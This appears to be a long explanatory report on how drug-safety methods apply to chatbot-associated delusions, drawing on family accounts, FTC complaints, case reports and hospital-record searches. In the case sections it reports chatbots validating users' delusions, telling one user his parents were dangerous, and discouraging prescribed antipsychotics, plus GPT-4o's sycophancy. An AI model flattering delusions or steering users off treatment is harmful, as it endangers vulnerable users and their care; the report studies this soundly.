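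Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical that helps control movement and is involved in reward. Drugs called dopamine agonists treat the disease by imitating dopamine. Two of the most widely used, pramipexole and ropinirole, went on sale in the United States in 1997, and doctors now also prescribe them for restless legs syndrome.

A man who starts one of these drugs for his tremor and is spending his evenings on slot machines six months later has little reason to connect the two. The gambling feels like his own choice. He may be ashamed and hide it, and a neurologist who asks only about tremor and stiffness will not hear about it. His wife may find the bank statements, but she has no more reason than he does to suspect the drug. Unlike someone with a delusion, he may know he is in trouble but not know the cause.

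Neurologists published reports linking Parkinson's treatment to pathological gambling. In 2000, Molina and colleagues in Madrid described 12 pathological gamblers with Parkinson's disease, most of whom had started gambling after their treatment began. In 2003, Driver-Dunckley, Samanta and Stacy reviewed the records of 1,884 patients seen in one year at a clinic in Phoenix, Arizona. They found nine whose gambling had caused financial hardship. Eight were taking pramipexole and one was taking pergolide, both dopamine agonists.

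Dodd and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reported 11 more gamblers in 2005, all taking dopamine agonists. Seven had started gambling within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose. The other four took longer, but they stopped gambling after they stopped taking the drug. This timing was much better evidence of a link to the drugs than the number of cases, since many people gamble without taking them. These early papers do not report how often a spouse or child had raised concerns.

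Pramipexole's American label began to mention gambling in 2005, about eight years after the drug went on sale. Spontaneous reports already contained a signal by then. Gendreau and Potenza (2014) later searched FAERS for 2004 and 2007 and found a strong association between dopamine agonists and gambling in both years. The association was stronger in 2007, and they suggest that publicity may have encouraged people to report. The signal for hypersexuality was weak in 2004 and stronger in 2007. They found no reports of compulsive shopping in either year, so they suggest that it might be no more common on these drugs than off them.

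The largest count comes from *Reports of pathological gambling, hypersexuality, and compulsive shopping* (Moore, Glenmullen and Mattison, 2014), which searched 2.7 million serious FAERS reports from 2003 to 2012 for ten MedDRA terms that describe such behaviour. It found 1,580 events, 710 of them reported for the six dopamine agonists on the American market and 870 for all other drugs. It also calculated a proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a drug's reports that concern a given harm with the same share for other drugs. The ratio was 277.6 for dopamine agonists as a group, 455.9 for pramipexole and 152.5 for ropinirole.

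Gambling, sex, shopping and similar compulsions made up about 0.03% of serious reports on the other drugs (870 events). The ratio of 277.6 means that their share was roughly 9%, or about one in eleven, for dopamine agonists. These are shares of reports, so they don't show how many patients developed a compulsion or how much the drugs raised anyone's risk. Publicity and lawsuits must have prompted some of the reports, but even if they had made such reports ten times as common for dopamine agonists, the ratio would still have been about 28 without that effect.

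To find out how many patients had a problem, researchers had to ask them. Weintraub and colleagues published the largest such study in 2010, covering 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. They found a compulsive disorder in 17.1% of patients on dopamine agonists and 6.9% of those on other treatment. Compulsive buying affected 5.7% of all the patients and gambling 5.0%, so compulsive buying was at least as common as gambling even though it was absent from FAERS in 2004 and 2007. Perhaps it went unreported because people see heavy shopping as a matter of character, whereas they recognise a gambling debt as an event.

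The study observed patients at a single point in time, so it could not prove by itself that the drugs caused the behaviour. Several kinds of evidence together made a strong case. The behaviour began after patients started the drugs, and Doyle (2014) reports in *Parkinson’s drugs linked to impulse control disorders* that it often stopped when they stopped taking them. People who took the drugs for restless legs also developed the behaviour, which made Parkinson's disease an unlikely explanation.

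Moore and colleagues complained in 2014 that none of the six drugs yet had a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American label. An invited commentary on their paper, co-written by the psychiatrist Gregory Pontone and quoted in The Hospitalist's *Warn patients of risk, then monitor*, favoured warning patients and then monitoring them. Labels now go some way towards this by instructing prescribers to ask patients or their caregivers specifically about new urges, because patients may not recognise the behaviour as abnormal. This gives the wife a chance to report changes before she suspects anything.

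The same problem took even longer to recognise with aripiprazole, an antipsychotic that acts partly like a dopamine agonist. Moore and colleagues found 37 events and a ratio of 8.6. The FDA issued a safety warning about compulsive behaviour in people taking the drug in 2016, more than 13 years after approving it.

### Montelukast and children's behaviour

Montelukast is a tablet for asthma and hay fever that the FDA approved in 1998, and doctors often prescribe it to small children. Some parents noticed nightmares, aggression or low mood soon after their child started it. A four-year-old can't report that her dreams changed after she started a drug, so a parent has to notice both the change and when it began. Parents sometimes also saw the behaviour improve when they stopped the drug. But young children have nightmares and tantrums anyway, and asthma itself disturbs sleep.

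The manufacturer added depression and suicidal behaviour to montelukast's label in 2007, and the FDA announced a review in 2008. In 2019 parents described their children's experiences to an FDA advisory meeting. By then the agency had found 82 suicides among FAERS reports on the drug, at least 19 of them in people aged 17 or younger. It imposed a boxed warning in March 2020, 22 years after approval.

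Other evidence did not support the reports about montelukast. The FDA had used Sentinel, its network of insurance and health records, to compare patients on montelukast with similar patients on inhaled steroids. It found no increase in hospital treatment for depression or in self-harm. The FDA still imposed the warning, partly because many doctors and families did not know about the risk. It also advised against using the drug for mild hay fever when other treatments work.

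The decision is defensible. Parents' reports were strong enough to justify a warning about a drug with good alternatives, although they could not show how many children it harmed. Hospital records miss most nightmares, because few parents take a child to hospital for one. They are more useful for detecting serious self-harm, and the comparison was reassuring on that point.

### Suicidal thoughts on antidepressants

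Many patients on antidepressants noticed the harm but had trouble persuading others that the drug was involved. In 1990 the psychiatrist Martin Teicher and colleagues described six patients who developed intense suicidal thoughts within weeks of starting fluoxetine (Prozac). The following year, an FDA advisory committee concluded that there was no credible evidence of a causal link. Depression itself causes suicidal thoughts, so doctors could always attribute them to the illness.

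In 2002 the BBC broadcast a documentary about another antidepressant, paroxetine, and viewers sent 1,374 emails. Charles Medawar and Andrew Herxheimer later compared users' accounts with Yellow Cards from professionals. They argued that users described suicidal feelings and withdrawal symptoms more clearly, often linking them to a change of dose, and that the coding of the Yellow Cards had obscured some of what doctors had written. The viewers who wrote in were unlikely to be a fair sample of people taking the drug, but investigators learned from their accounts what to look for and when.

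The FDA pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants, with more than 4,400 young patients. Companies had coded suicidal behaviour in some paroxetine trials as "emotional lability", a term that usually means rapid changes of mood, so experts at Columbia University reclassified 427 events without knowing who had taken the drug. About 4% of the children on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and none died by suicide. The FDA ordered a boxed warning in 2004. A later analysis of adult trials found a higher risk in people under 25 but not in older adults, a difference that spontaneous reports could not have established.

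Bereaved families also made this case at an FDA hearing in February 2004. British regulators have since given families a more regular role. The Commission on Human Medicines advises the MHRA, and patients and families attended meetings of its working group on antidepressant risks in 2025. The commission also considers Yellow Cards as written evidence from patients.

Reports on antidepressants remain few. The health minister Baroness Merron said in a parliamentary reply that there were 2,911 Yellow Cards on these drugs in 2024 (Alton, 2025). More than 8 million people take them in England alone, so there was fewer than one report for every 2,700 users.

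### What a chatbot lacks

That last calculation is possible only because pharmacies record what they dispense. Researchers can use these records to count the people exposed to a drug, which gives the denominator, and to identify who took it and when. The FDA's study of montelukast depended on such records. No health service has an equivalent list of chatbot users. A chatbot's provider knows how many accounts it has, but an account does not always correspond to one person, and doctors' records rarely mention chatbot use.

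Prescribers can also help find harms that patients don't notice. A neurologist who starts a patient on pramipexole knows the patient is taking it, expects to see the patient again and can receive a warning from the regulator. Once the label included advice to ask about gambling, neurologists could find cases before anybody suspected the drug. Nobody prescribes a general-purpose chatbot, so no particular professional has the job of asking Martin about his. Reporting schemes can work without a prescriber, but somebody else then has to consider the product as a possible cause. The Yellow Card scheme, for example, accepts reports on e-cigarettes and on herbal remedies that people buy for themselves, as well as on software and AI that count as medical devices.

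In several patients the gambling followed a dose increase, which helped to identify the drug as the cause. The nearest equivalents to dose for a chatbot are hours of use and number of messages, but they measure exposure poorly. Two hours spent correcting a spreadsheet differ from two hours in which the chatbot agrees with a user's false belief that they have made a mathematical discovery. Heavy use can also be a symptom of illness. Patients sometimes take too many tablets because they are ill, but there is usually a prescribed dose to compare with what they took.

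AI products also change over time. Pramipexole was the same molecule in 1997 and in 2012, so Moore and colleagues could combine ten years of reports. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was in general use for only a few days. Combining reports labeled only "ChatGPT, spring 2025" might hide a fault that only one version had. A drug's effects vary between patients even though the tablets are the same, whereas users of a single ChatGPT version also receive different replies, depending on what they have typed and sometimes on what the system has stored about them.

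The chatbot is easier to study than a medicine in one respect, because a conversation log can preserve every reply a user received, whereas a neurologist has to trust that a patient took the tablets. But most people who might report a harm cannot get the log. A wife who suspects her husband's medicine can read the name, strength and date on the pharmacy label, while Martin's sister would have to get comparable information from his phone.

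## What can family and friends report, and how accurate are they?

Relatives are often in the best position to say that someone has changed, though they may have little idea why. Martin's sister may never read the AI conversation on his phone, but she knows that before it began he slept through the night and came to dinner, so she can tell that he has stopped. A doctor meeting him for the first time has nothing to compare him with, and the provider's staff know only what he types.

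### What relatives notice

Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the British newspaper The Observer, describes one family's experience of such a change. Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker, began using xAI's chatbot Grok to look for ways to earn money at home. Within days he was talking to it for hours at a time. He told his family what he was learning from Grok, which he came to call "he". Then he stopped sleeping, spoke erratically and thought he was having a fatal brain haemorrhage. His partner, Megan, thought he seemed drunk, although he had been sober for more than a decade.

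The family called paramedics and took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home each time. In April 2025 he damaged a neighbour's property and begged the police to jail him, hoping to force a medical assessment. He entered a psychiatric hospital under the Mental Health Act that day.

Megan and Susie, Jim's sister, saw nearly everything about his episode except its possible cause. Megan did not know who or what Grok was. The family encouraged Jim to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. Jim knew he was ill and suspected the chatbot, but he could not make himself understood. His doctors now believe extended chatbot use led to the episode, though it took months for anyone else to make the connection. He had never had psychosis or mania before, but he had a history of trauma and drug use that an investigator would want to consider.

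If Megan had filed a report in March, it would probably have described a sleepless, confused man and named no product, so it would have been invalid under the drug rules. If she had been asked how Jim was spending his time, she might have mentioned Grok before anyone suspected it.

Other families and friends describe different signs. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a world-changing mathematical discovery, stopped eating and saw less of his sons, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. His colleagues became concerned about his work. Spending can also be a sign. A man from New York State who gave his name as James spent $900 on a computer, hoping to use it to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Joe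 Alary of Toronto told Longmore, in *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling*, that he had lost tens of thousands of dollars and become estranged from family and friends.

A user's estrangement from family and friends is a warning sign, but it also cuts off the people who could report it. A brother who last saw the user in February can describe well how they were then but knows little about how they were in April, so a report should state when the reporter last saw the user.

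### The Human Line Project

The Human Line Project has the largest collection of such accounts that journalists have described. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, is a business coach in Quebec whose uncle, a man in his fifties, created a chatbot companion called AlisS and believed it could love him. The uncle cut off most of his relatives, and his work as an accountant suffered. Brisson's mother eventually called the police, and the uncle spent three weeks in hospital. Brisson launched the project at the end of March 2025, while his uncle was still in hospital, according to Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*.

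Brisson searched Reddit for people describing similar experiences and invited them to fill in a Google form, which they could do anonymously. He told Michigan Public that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week and received around ten responses, six of which involved a death or a hospital stay. Harrison Dupré instead reports, in *Support Group Launches for People Suffering “AI Psychosis”*, that six of the first eight or so responses described suicides or hospitalisations.

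The collection had passed 50 submissions when Harrison Dupré wrote about it. By April 2026 it had grown to 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies, according to Pulitzer Center. In early May the BBC reported 414 cases from 31 countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. These later totals do not show how many people died or went to hospital.

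None of these numbers gives a rate. Six of the ten responses Brisson received described severe outcomes, but about 15 of the 25 people approached did not reply. The share among all 25 could be anywhere from 24%, if none of those 15 had a severe outcome to describe, to 84%, if all of them did. Brisson also chose the 25 because they had already written about a crisis, so even a complete set of replies would not give a rate for ordinary users. The 414 cases have no usable denominator either, since most chatbot users have presumably never heard of the project.

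Readers can't use the collection to rank chatbots by safety. Many of the stories involve ChatGPT, but it also has the most users. The 414 cases may also involve fewer than 414 affected users, because the group includes both recovered users and relatives, and a mother and son might each submit an anonymous account of the same episode.

Members noticed that many episodes seemed to begin or worsen in late April and early May 2025, around the time of an OpenAI update that extended ChatGPT's memory across a user's past conversations. A cluster like this would interest a drug regulator because it could be a safety signal. But the project was only weeks old at the time, and its members were finding people through recent Reddit posts, so recent episodes were likely to be over-represented. Members also compare transcripts and discuss words that recur in them, such as "recursion" and "spiral". Someone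 who joins those discussions before writing an account may remember the episode in the group's terms.

The group also works with lawyers who are suing AI companies, and Brisson told The Hustle that his first reaction to his uncle's illness was "this is the next mass tort", meaning a large set of injury claims against the same companies. This legal interest may affect who comes forward and what they emphasise, though it doesn't make their accounts false.

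The project has been more useful for finding cases that researchers can examine closely. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations, obtained with the project's help, from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers could read what the chatbots had written, which relatives can rarely provide.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

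Some Americans have reported their concerns to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC keeps complaints in a database that law enforcement agencies can search, but it does not settle individual complaints. In 2025 the magazine WIRED requested every complaint that mentioned ChatGPT and received 200, dating from January 2023 to August 2025. Most were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. Seven alleged that ChatGPT had caused delusions, paranoia or a spiritual crisis, and all of these dated from March 2025 or later.

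A mother in Salt Lake City made one of the seven reports by phone in March 2025. She said that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. The published summary does not give his age, so it is unclear whether he was an adult.

Her call provides much of what an investigator would need, including a product, an event and a reporter who could answer further questions. The investigator could also check her allegation against the conversation log. She may have read the messages herself or heard about them from her son. His account could be less reliable, because a man who already thinks his parents are dangerous might say that ChatGPT agreed with him when it had not.

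By contrast, in another of the seven complaints, a person in North Carolina wrote that OpenAI had stolen their "soulprint", apparently without recognising that this belief might be false. A clerk sorting complaints by subject might well file it under theft of personal data.

Seven complaints in two and a half years is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Few people would think of contacting a consumer agency when a relative becomes psychotic, so the low number reflects the FTC's role more than how often such episodes occur.

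### How well informants do in medicine

Doctors have long relied on relatives when a condition impairs a patient's insight, and researchers have tested how far they should. In a study of 34 patients in Naples who were having a first episode of psychosis, Del Vecchio and colleagues (2015) found that relatives had started the search for help in about three-quarters of cases. The sample was small and included only people who reached treatment. The finding supports the idea that families recognise that something is wrong, but Jim's family recognised it too and still encouraged him to use the laptop.

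The best figures on accuracy come from dementia research. In the Informant Questionnaire on Cognitive Decline in the Elderly (IQCODE), a relative rates how the person's memory and everyday abilities have changed over ten years, from 1 ("much improved") to 5 ("much worse"). A Cochrane review by Quinn and colleagues (2014) pooled studies of people living in the community and found that the questionnaire identified 80% of people with dementia (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled it out in 84% of those without it (its specificity).

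Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have dementia. At those rates, relatives' answers would correctly flag 80 of them and miss 20, but would also flag 144 of the 900 people without dementia. Only 80 of the 224 flagged people, or 36%, would have dementia. The proportion would be much lower for a rarer condition. Relatives' answers are therefore a good reason to examine someone, but they are too unreliable to base a diagnosis on.

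The AD8 is shorter, with eight questions about changes in the person, such as repeating stories or losing interest in hobbies. Another Cochrane review, by Hendry and colleagues (2019), found a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 64% when two or more changes counted as a positive result. In 2007, Galvin and colleagues, who developed the AD8, gave it to patients themselves. Patients' answers were of some use in identifying dementia, but less than their relatives' answers.

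These studies compare relatives' answers with a clinical diagnosis, which is a stronger standard than the one used in questionnaires that measure insight by assuming the carer is right. But doctors usually talk to a relative before diagnosing dementia, so the comparison isn't fully independent and may make relatives seem more accurate than they are.

For mania, which is closer to Martin's case, the most relevant evidence concerns young people. Youngstrom and colleagues (2015) combined studies of rating scales for bipolar disorder in children and adolescents, and found that caregivers' ratings identified the disorder better than ratings by teachers or by the young people themselves. It is less certain that this finding applies to a sister reporting on a 34-year-old who lives alone.

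Relatives report less accurately on what someone is thinking. Jones and colleagues (2019) interviewed more than 5,000 American adolescents and a parent of each. About half of the parents whose child had thought about suicide did not know. A parent's report of "no suicidal thoughts" may therefore mean only that the child never mentioned any.

Achenbach and colleagues (2005) combined studies in which adults and people who knew them described the same problems. The correlation between the two accounts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.68 for substance use, 0.43 for inner problems such as anxiety and low mood, and 0.44 for outward problems such as aggression. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, but they only partly fit the usual rule that relatives are more accurate about behaviour they can see than about inner states. Agreement was higher for substance use,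 but it was about as low for outward problems, which other people can see, as for inner ones.

Perhaps this is because drinking is easier to count than aggression, which observers judge by their own idea of normal behaviour. If so, "How many nights last week was he awake after 3 a.m.?" should get a better answer than "Has he been behaving strangely?" Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy. If Martin says he is sleeping well and his sister says he isn't, their disagreement is no reason to distrust her.

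### Hindsight, conflict and unseen conversations

In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people the same description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, but told only some of them how it had ended. Those people judged that outcome to have been more likely than people who did not know the ending did. Relatives looking back on a breakdown or a death also know the outcome. Megan said of Jim, "Looking back now, I can see the decline," but at the time she thought he seemed drunk. A report should include both observations and note which came first.

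Searching for an explanation can also distort what people remember. In 1958 the psychologist Denis Stott reported that mothers of children with Down's syndrome recalled more emotional shocks during pregnancy than other mothers did. The following year, researchers in Paris showed that the syndrome comes from an extra chromosome. This chromosome is nearly always present from conception, so the shocks could not have caused the syndrome. The mothers had probably searched their memories harder because they wanted an explanation.

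A bereaved family has an even stronger reason to search for an explanation. Transformer, a publication about AI, recounts the case of a 35-year-old Florida man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia whom police shot dead in April 2025. He had "reportedly been trouble-free" until he fell in love with a ChatGPT persona that he later believed OpenAI had killed. He punched his father in a fight before the police came. An investigator would interpret the case very differently if he had not been well beforehand, and grieving relatives can simplify that sort of detail. Medical records, old text messages and bank statements would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

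Family conflict is harder to correct for, because the chatbot use may have caused the conflict. Dex, a founder of the Human Line Project, was going through a divorce when he told Michigan Public that his marriage ended after his wife said she had begun communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. A divorcing husband may have seen more than anyone else, so an analyst can't simply discount his report, but he could also gain from showing that his wife is ill. Someone with no stake in the divorce, such as a colleague or friend, might be able to confirm the most important parts.

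Accounts like Dex's are also hard to assess because many people who have never used a chatbot believe they can talk to spirits. A husband who finds the idea absurd may call it a delusion, while his wife's friends would call it faith. A member whose wife also used ChatGPT to contact what she says are spirits told Harrison Dupré, "We don't know that it's psychosis," though he thought the belief was fixed and the behaviour psychotic. Relatives who dislike AI may similarly describe a man who enjoys three hours a night with a chatbot as an addict. Details such as missed work or unpaid bills help an analyst tell harm from disapproval.

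Finally, most relatives have not seen the conversations. James's friends knew that he was excited about an AI project but did not realise how deeply he had been drawn in until he sent them a newspaper article about Brooks. Relatives who have read some of the messages may have seen only the most alarming ones, and reading the rest without permission raises legal and ethical questions. Relatives may also call every chatbot "ChatGPT", so some cases could be counted against the wrong product.

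### What to ask a relative

Nobody appears to have tested relatives' reports of chatbot-associated delusions against full conversation logs and clinical interviews. The ratings below are therefore judgements based on the medical studies and the cases above.

| Question | How reliable is a relative's answer? | What would improve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Has the person's sleep, eating or social life changed? | Good, if they live together or meet often | A comparison with a particular earlier month |
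| Has there been unusual spending, lost work, police contact or a hospital stay? | Good for events the relative witnessed | Bank statements, letters or records |
| Which change came first? | Fair, but open to hindsight | Dated texts, emails or photographs |
| How many hours a day did the person use a chatbot? | Fair for use in shared rooms, poor for use at night | Screen-time records |
| What did the person say they believed? | Fair for remarks the relative heard | The person's own words |
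| Which chatbot and version was it? | Fair for the name, poor for the version | A screenshot or subscription receipt |
| What did the chatbot write? | Poor, unless the relative read it | Complete messages with dates |
| Was the person thinking about suicide? | A "yes" deserves urgent attention; a "no" is weak evidence | A clinician's interview |
| Did the chatbot cause the change? | Poor | Investigation of the whole case |

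The last question can still be useful if relatives only have to report a suspicion, as on drug reporting forms. It works best after the questions about sleep, money and daily life, because a relative who has just blamed the chatbot may remember the previous two months differently. Megan could have answered those earlier questions when Jim still seemed drunk to her.

Relatives also need to be able to answer "don't know", as they can on the AD8. If Martin's sister leaves the name of the chatbot blank, an analyst can phone her and ask what the icon on his phone looked like, but the analyst would have no reason to call if she had guessed "ChatGPT".

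## What can clinicians and health records show?

Clinicians can usually do more than a relative to investigate a case. They can take a history of illness and drug use, make a diagnosis, and see whether the symptoms fade once treatment begins. Martin's doctor could do all of this without learning about the chatbot. When doctors ask about chatbot use and the patient shares the conversation, a single case can reveal a great deal, although it rarely settles what caused the illness.

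### A case from San Francisco

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old patient of the University of California, San Francisco, whom they call Ms A. She worked in medicine and took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never had psychosis or mania.

Ms A started using GPT-4o after being on call left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". She asked it mundane questions, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT replied that it could never replace her brother, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging.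 It told her "You're not crazy" as she grew more convinced.

Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, began reducing the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. The delusions cleared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She returned to ChatGPT, named it Alfred and talked with it at length. Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She went back on cariprazine and left hospital after three days.

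### Stopping and restarting

Drug-safety assessors generally check whether the event followed the exposure at a plausible interval and whether anything else could explain it. They also check whether the patient improved after stopping the product (dechallenge) and whether the problem returned when the patient restarted it (rechallenge). If jaundice clears when a patient stops a tablet and returns when she takes it again, and she has no other liver disease, the tablet is a likely cause.

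Ms A's case seems to fit this pattern. She became ill during heavy chatbot use, recovered in hospital and relapsed after going back to the chatbot. But several other things also changed at those times.

| | Before the first admission | During recovery | Before the relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Heavy use | Stopped | Heavy use |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Restarted |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Dose reduced | Restarted |
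| Sleep | Very little | Medication available for sleep | Very little |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |

Any row of the table could explain at least part of her illness. Lost sleep can bring on mania, stimulants can cause psychosis, and stopping an antipsychotic can lead to a relapse. The evidence against the chatbot would be much stronger if Ms A had relapsed after returning to ChatGPT while sleeping well, off the stimulant and still on cariprazine, because only one row would have changed. No doctor could ethically arrange that test, but patients often go back to a chatbot on their own, and a doctor who records the date of every change could learn from what follows.

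The World Health Organization-Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) system grades the link between a drug and an adverse event. A link is "probable" if the timing is reasonable, the patient improved after stopping the drug and another cause is unlikely. It is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but an illness or another drug could also explain the event. It is "unlikely" if the timing makes a link improbable or another explanation is more likely. Two further grades cover reports with too little information. By these definitions, the link between ChatGPT and Ms A's psychosis is "possible".

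A case of this kind could not easily reach the top grade, "certain", which requires an event so distinctive that it points to the product, such as a severe allergic reaction immediately after a dose of a drug the patient has had before. A delusion about a chatbot may not be distinctive enough, because people have long had delusions about radio and television without anyone concluding that these caused the illness. WHO-UMC accepts that very few drug reports are "certain" either, and warns that its grades cannot prove a connection.

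Pierre and colleagues could read what the chatbot had written before Ms A's first admission, a kind of evidence that drug assessors lack. They concluded that the chatbot had helped to form her delusions and had not merely featured in them. In the logs, Ms A also pushed the chatbot towards fantasy, so each influenced the other.

In the relapse, by contrast, her delusions returned largely without the chatbot's encouragement. ChatGPT had by then moved her automatically to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues take this as support for the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. This support is fairly weak because a person who has had one episode can have another for different reasons. She had also restarted a different product from the one she had stopped.

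### A case in which drugs came first

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case with a more obvious alternative cause. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took a large dose of magic mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. His partner and a friend went with him to a British emergency department.

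He gave the doctors a transcript of a conversation with ChatGPT that began after he had taken the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department. The chatbot advised him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also said he might be "a prototype for what's next", played down the idea that he was manic and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness and that any contribution from the chatbot is speculative.

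The man's refusal of olanzapine in the emergency department is a second adverse event, which an assessor should grade separately. He said that the chatbot's advice had influenced him, and the transcript contains such advice, so the chatbot is more likely to have contributed to the refusal than to the mania. Some doubt remains because he refused olanzapine again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots.

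He recovered without the drug during that later stay, while avoiding psychedelics. He later called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis", and he wrote his own account for the published report. He recalled that at the time he had believed he was thinking more clearly than ever.

### The search at Vanderbilt

Doctors tend to publish cases that are unusual and well documented, so published cases can't show how often something happens. Health records offer a better chance of showing this through active surveillance, the drug-safety term for searching for cases instead of waiting for reports. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

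The study began with notes written between December 2022 and mid-April 2026 about patients receiving mental health care, and extracted those containing AI-related words. It included only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Two researchers then read the notes, removed accidental matches and sorted the patients into three groups. They agreed 86.1% of the time, and a colleague settled their disagreements.

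The search covered 215,712 patients and narrowed them to 73. In 28 of them, chatbot use appeared to have made psychosis worse, which was the study's definition of "AI psychosis". Another 28 had delusions about AI but no evidence of chatbot use in their notes. The remaining 17 had used AI in ways that seemed harmless, such as looking up recipes.

The 28 cases of AI psychosis amount to 0.013% of the patients, or about one in 7,700. The share among patients with psychosis would be higher, because most people who receive mental health care are not psychotic. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the share among them would be about 0.26%.

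The Vanderbilt figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, although Bergson and colleagues say that the two converge. OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients whose doctors had described a harmful link at some point in more than three years.

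The figure helps explain why clinicians disagree about how common these cases are. Twenty-eight cases in 40 months is fewer than one a month for a large medical centre, so many of its clinicians would never have seen one. Even if the harm were real, the psychiatrist John Torous might never see the wave of patients he described to Harvard Gazette.

### Amplifiers, objects and catalysts

Bergson and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role, using categories that Torous and his co-authors had proposed. They classed it as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, as the object of the delusion in six and as the catalyst of a new illness in three. One case fitted no category.

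They found no "coauthors", the chatbots that help to write the delusional story. That may have more to do with what doctors write down than with how the patients used chatbots. A doctor's note might record that a man "talks to ChatGPT about his mission", but it is unlikely to show whether he or the chatbot added each part of the story. Someone could judge that from Ms A's logs, but with only her hospital notes they might have called the chatbot an amplifier.

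Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI and 18% of those whose use seemed harmless. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about the strange things they are starting to experience. However, the chatbot was categorized as a catalyst for at most three of these 17 patients, and 25 of all 28 had a history of taking psychiatric medication.

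Doctors' record-keeping could account for some of the difference. Doctors usually ask more about a patient's recent life when psychosis is new, so they are more likely to hear about chatbot use. Patients who have been ill for years also accumulate hundreds of notes, any of which might mention a harmless use of ChatGPT, such as getting a recipe. This would add people well past their first episode to the harmless group.

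The dates of the cases are also hard to interpret. Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases in the 23 months after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and only four in the 17 months before. Bergson and colleagues note that GPT-4o was known for sycophancy but say their design cannot establish cause. Many more people were using chatbots by then, doctors had begun to read about "AI psychosis", and ChatGPT appears in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases.

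### The Danish search

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard had already done a similar search in Denmark. Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital, had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. The team searched more than ten million notes from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, such as "ChatGBT", that ChatGPT had suggested at their request (Petrova, 2026, in *AI and mental health*).

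The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read them independently and discussed disagreements. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Of these, 11 had worsening delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five had eating disorders and used chatbots to count calories. A few others had worsening mania or used chatbots compulsively. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for information about their symptoms, informal therapy or company.

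| | Vanderbilt | Central Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2022 to April 2026 | September 2022 to June 2025 |
| Patients searched | 215,712 | Nearly 54,000 |
| Search terms | AI-related words | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings |
| Harms counted | Worsened psychosis | Any apparent harm to mental health |
| Patients harmed | 28 (0.013%) | 38 (about 0.07%) |
| Patients with worsened psychosis or delusions | 28 (0.013%) | 11 (about 0.02%) |

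As a share of patients, the Danish total is about five times as high, but most of that gap disappears when only psychosis and delusions are compared. The remaining difference may mean little, because the Danish patients were all in specialist psychiatric services and may have been more severely ill on average, and because a few more or fewer cases would noticeably change either percentage.

### Why both counts are probably too low

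Both studies could include as cases only patients whose chatbot use someone had written down. Petrova reports that Danish doctors do not routinely ask about it, so the researchers found patients who had happened to mention it. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that his team saw only "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks growing staff awareness explains part of the rise in such notes over time.

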